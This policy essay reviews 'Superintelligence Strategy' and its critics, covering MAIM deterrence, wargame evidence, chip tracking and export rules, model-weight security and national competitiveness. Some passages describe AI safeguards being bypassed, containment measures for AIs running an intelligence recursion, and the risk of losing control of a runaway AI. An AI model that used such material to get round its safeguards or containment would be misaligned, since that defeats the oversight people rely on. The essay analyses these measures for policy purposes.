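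Governments don't decide by averages. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might hold back even when the odds favored racing, because they would not want to lose an enormous investment or start a war. But he also thinks fear of losing could make leaders reckless, and that a government might let private companies, which do most of the work, carry on because stopping them could forfeit the race.

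### Retaliation and false alarms

In a December 2025 review of the debate for IAPS, Delaney lists fear of retaliation among the main reasons China might not attack. The United States could publicly commit to a harsh response. Its AI datacenters are also closely tied to its economy and armed forces, so an attack that China intended as limited might not look limited to Washington. But American leaders could wrongly assume that China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Starting with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage would make China's warning more believable and leave time to negotiate.

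Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60%, partly because he thinks American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. His estimate also depends on whether China would limit its own AI work. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, he thinks the United States would probably escalate. If China accepted limits, a joint slowdown would be much easier to agree on. A state that wants its sabotage to be seen as self-defense therefore has to restrain its own AI development too, which is hard for a government that already fears it is losing.

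Timing makes this worse, because rivals have to act before there is a superintelligence that could stop them, when their evidence is still weak. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge that such threats are coercive by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. They may be right, but a country whose datacenter has been attacked is unlikely to agree.

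Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence in *Against racing to AGI*. They too can imagine a state firing missiles at a datacenter because it wrongly believes the most advanced AI is being trained there. But an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they say they cannot tell which risk is greater.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that deterrence would be temporary. They expect algorithms and chips to keep improving until developers can surpass today's most advanced AI without giant datacenters, leaving much less to attack. Deterrence would give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. But the standoff might also make AI harder to control, because states that expect to fight would want AI that seeks power over their enemies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open which effect would be larger.

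### Evidence from games

Nobody has tested MAIM against a real recursion, so some of the evidence comes from game theory. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China, starting with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first all make the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI.

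Human players behave similarly. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other in secret while both keep building, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development in a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

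In one AI Futures exercise, China was competent, alarmed about extinction and unwilling to accept American dominance, conditions that should have favored MAIM. Conventional missiles destroyed datacenters holding much of the world's computing power, but the AIs still won easily. However, the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to act, and one person involved thought China could have played more aggressively.

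These results support the forecast that states would sabotage one another. They give less support to the idea that the threat would deter, because the players carry out the sabotage and the race goes on. But the evidence is weak. The number of games is small, as Abecassis admits, and the players face no real consequences. Whoever runs the game also has to decide how much damage an attack does, which is a main point of dispute. Designers also have some reason to avoid a game in which everyone is deterred from the start, because it would not be very interesting to play. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which would test the question more directly.

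### Alternatives to MAIM

MIRI would keep the threats but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power. Chip factories and big datacenters are far easier to monitor than the share of research that AI does, and stopping them would leave a wide margin of safety. But the world would forgo or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. Enforcing this line would also take more resolve, since a government would have to threaten an attack over a building full of chips that might never be used for anything dangerous. Abecassis suggests adding inducements, including a share of the benefits for states that comply.

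Mazarr would replace the threats with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on AI progress everywhere, and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, they would make both their AI industries and their wider societies resilient. This suits the gradual path he expects, in which AI causes a series of separate crises, such as an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack. Mazarr concedes that leaders might think differently if a single profound threshold appeared. Each side would then know that a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

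RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, also relies on resilience. They want the United States to prepare to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries and to keep as many long-term options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium both avoid the problem of deciding when to attack. But neither would do much to stop another country from attempting a recursion and losing control of it, and hardening US datacenters would do little to protect against a runaway AI from elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a secretive, heavily fortified race to cause panic. In a review for IAPS, Delaney identifies work that would be useful under any of these strategies: developing ways to verify an agreement, researching how to keep AI under control, and making sure the US government understands the risks well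 enough to monitor domestic AI research.

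## Keeping AI from terrorists and building national strength

Sabotage can only deter someone who has a project to lose. A terrorist group planning to release a pathogen has no giant datacenter to attack, and it may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to influence the intentions of superpowers but limit the capabilities of rogue actors, their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. They model this on how great powers cooperated to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. This nonproliferation part of the plan would control chips, secret information and the AI models that companies offer to the public. Another part, competitiveness, aims to make a country stronger.

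Nonproliferation and competitiveness are less contentious than MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, who reject MAIM as described, think many of the paper's proposals are worth adopting, especially those in these two parts. Mowshowitz calls both parts conventional and thinks nearly everyone can support more domestic chip manufacturing, at least in principle.

### Tracking AI chips

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Officials can count chips but not algorithms, and the compute (processing power) behind a model strongly affects its abilities. The paper cites a correlation of over 95% between compute and scores on standard benchmarks.

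Sellers of high-end chips would need a license that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could get an exemption if they reported every resale and relocation. Inspectors would visit datacenters to check that the chips were at their recorded locations, and tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, could monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips, so that nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then resell it.

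A change to a chip's firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could make it possible to verify roughly where the chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way. Light travels 600 km in that time, so the chip cannot be farther away than that. Light in optical fiber is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to about 400 km. Each server's limit defines a circle around it, and with several servers in different places, the chip must be where the circles overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, usually enough to identify the country.

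A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive early. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel from a Singapore server to a chip in Shenzhen and back. The smuggler's best option would be to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a machine in Singapore, which is one reason to make chips hard to tamper with.

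Firmware could also make a chip shut down in an unauthorized country, stop working unless its supplier regularly renewed its permission, or block connections to chips not on an approved list. "Superintelligence Strategy" does not present these measures as foolproof. It suggests measuring success by the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown.

### American chip policy in late 2026

That number is probably large. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he describes a new system for detecting smuggling but concedes that no company can stop it alone.

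Senators asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, found the answers evasive. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, yet later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers did not need a license because on paper it was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it continued to get chips from other Nvidia customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a rule for this kind of case, which would require every resale to be reported. Its example of smuggling is a Singapore facility that reroutes chips to China.

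US policy on legal chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then reversed itself three months later for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet American export limits (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it eased the rules for the H200, which companies use to train and run advanced models. Very few H200s had reached China by July, according to a commerce official quoted in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government had arranged to collect a 25% tariff on H200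 sales, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

On November 16 the administration tightened the rules again, just as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that this will hurt Chinese companies that train models in foreign datacenters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company. They also need one to send chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a datacenter that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

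Congress may add location checks through the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

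The bill may not lead to location checks at all. Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. It lets the Commerce Department choose from about four mechanisms, and periodic audits alone would be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, mainly objects that a smuggler can move chips before the auditors arrive unless the audits are random or at very short notice. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. In November, negotiators were still working on adding the bill to the annual defense bill.

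Huang represents the main objection to chip controls. He argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market did the United States a disservice, and he told the Senate that the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. He has a commercial interest, but his argument has some force. Customers who cannot buy American chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones, and the United States cannot put location checks in chips that its companies do not make. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that China was already spending as much on its chip industry each year as the United States provided in total under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes domestic chip factories. Selling China more Nvidia chips would probably not have changed that plan.

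### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and train it to do harm. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes protecting weights from terrorists and insiders, though not from a superpower.

"Superintelligence Strategy" warns that some employees might release model weights because they believe everyone should have access to the technology, or even that AIs themselves should be free. Others might visit an adversarial country, where officials could press them to reveal research secrets before letting them leave. Many of the proposed remedies are ordinary, such as automatic screen locks, closed blinds during internal presentations and access to weights only for people who need it. Governments could share intelligence about hackers and let companies vet job applicants more thoroughly. Companies could also announce, truthfully or not, that their weights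 contain hidden backdoors, so that thieves would be afraid to use them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls security against superpowers implausible, for much the same reasons it rejects a Manhattan Project. According to the paper, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. Companies would have to remove many of them, which would send their talent abroad, and move everyone else to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues also think such measures would make conflict more likely, and China might well see an isolated site as a bid for dominance.

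Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a superpower's theft of an AI model less dangerous than the model's public release, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make bioweapons. But theft creates another copy to guard. If China stole an American model that could design pathogens, terrorists could get it through a leak in either country.

### Safeguards and open-weight models

The paper proposes several layers of defense for models that the public can use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass such defenses before one succeeded. If each of two filters missed one dangerous request in 100, and their failures were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would get past both.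 In practice, a trick that gets past one filter may well get past the other. Mowshowitz was not convinced that safeguards are robust, and wrote in 2025 that every available system could be tricked.

AI companies would also check who their customers are, so that a verified virologist could discuss dangerous pathogens with a model but a new anonymous user could not. They could ban anyone who kept trying to break the safeguards. Governments would test the safeguards too, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends liability over licensing for AI developers, because best practices change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. If someone used a model to help make a weapon of mass destruction, courts would presume that its developer was partly responsible. This would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards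 without waiting for a regulator, although a small company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

These layers do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards or train it on virology papers. The developer cannot see what they do with it, and nobody can recall it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement not to release models with the skills of an expert virologist. For models below such thresholds, they would weigh the costs and benefits of each release, and they accept that open models can help safety research.

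Huang told senators that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate and help researchers make AI safer and more secure. These are good reasons to release most models, but they do not address the danger of releasing one that can help an amateur make a pathogen.

A bigger difficulty is that the ban works only if every leading developer complies, and many Chinese companies publish their models. If these trail American models by no more than Schmidt's estimate of six months, an ability that American companies restrict to verified scientists could be free to download within that time. American policy has not moved toward a ban. The November rule formally removed an export-control category for certain model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce, according to Morrison Foerster.

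The paper also describes safeguards against loss of control in case anyone attempts an intelligence recursion, which it currently advises against. Developers would cut the AIs doing the research off from the internet, limit their hacking skills, and have them check each other's code for backdoors. People would review the work as a last resort, which would slow the process to human speed. Developers in a race would be tempted to skip that step. Mowshowitz doubted that these measures would be enough.

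### Building national strength

The most important competitiveness measure is to build chip factories outside Taiwan, which "Superintelligence Strategy" describes as the only source of high-end AI chips. The paper says many analysts see a double-digit chance of a Chinese invasion in the next decade. An invasion could cut off the West's supply of new chips while China still had its own industry, so the paper recommends that Western governments subsidize factories at home despite the higher costs.

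"Superintelligence Strategy" would measure progress by the share of high-end AI chips that a country makes itself. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia was bringing advanced manufacturing back to the United States, but gave no such figure. Much of Washington's recent effort has gone into holding China back. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of an advanced type of chipmaking machine to China, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese shell companies to get Samsung or TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, to make AI chips for them. None of these restrictions would give the United States more chips if it lost access to Taiwan.

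*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that military strength depends on using new technology well. Its example is the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used to greater effect in the Second. It says countries should stop relying on Chinese parts for drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the president requested for a group of priorities that includes drones and much larger items such as shipbuilding.

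*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that armed forces use AI for cyberattacks and in command, where it can analyze battlefield data faster than any officer. Officers may start clicking "accept" without thinking, and a small error could set off a "flash war" before anyone can intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues would require human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, but not for every minor engagement. Recognizing which attacks are escalatory remains a problem. A drone that strays over a disputed border may alarm the other side even if its owner considers it minor, so the paper also calls for crisis hotlines.

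"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes easier visas for AI scientists, separate from wider immigration reform. In a survey it cites, 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates who worked in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties. The visa proposal is in tension with the paper's call for stricter vetting of employees, although a country could do both if the checks were quick.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes three legal duties for AI agents, which act on a person's behalf: to take reasonable care not to harm the public, not to lie outright, and to be loyal to the person they work for. Each agent would carry an ID linking it to an accountable person or organization. The paper would postpone deciding on rights for AIs, because they can copy themselves in seconds and could soon outnumber human voters. Mowshowitz points out that the proposal does not settle whether the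 user, the developer or the company deploying an agent pays when it causes harm. It also leaves open whether an agent can sign a contract for its owner.

To keep politics stable, Hendrycks and colleagues would give leaders AI forecasts of the effects of their decisions, and share some of the gains from automation by taxing AI services and paying rebates. But a government could later stop paying, so they also suggest giving every citizen a key to a portion of the country's compute that only that person could use or rent out. This would give citizens some of the bargaining power that workers now get from being able to strike. That power would be fragile if the government could also disable chips remotely, as the plan's anti-smuggling measures might allow.

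### Conflicts between the parts

"Superintelligence Strategy" justifies chip controls mainly by the danger from terrorists, but the controls in force are aimed at China. A group running a downloaded model would need far fewer than 760 chips, so the November threshold would hardly affect it. Customer checks and limits on open weights would do more to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its chips like nuclear material, China will do the same. They compare this with the American program that helped Russia secure its weapons materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States is trying to deprive China of chips, and it had no such aim with Russia's uranium. China has good reason to track its chips to keep them from terrorists, but much less reason to help the United States find chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in.

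The effect on deterrence is mixed. Better tracking would make it harder for any country to hide a large AI project. But chip controls widen the United States' lead over China, which gives China more reason to attack. Weak security narrows that lead by leaving American models open to theft, though announcing backdoors would make a stolen model less useful to China.

Building strength can also look like racing. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that superpowers compete over chip production and drones instead of trying to be the only one with capable AI. Drones do little to bring a country closer to superintelligence, but an intelligence recursion would need enormous numbers of chips. Making its own chips would also leave the United States less exposed to a blocked supply chain, which is one of the threats behind MAIM. The danger to Taiwan gives the United States a strong reason to build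 chip factories anyway, but China could reasonably want to inspect the datacenters that use the chips.
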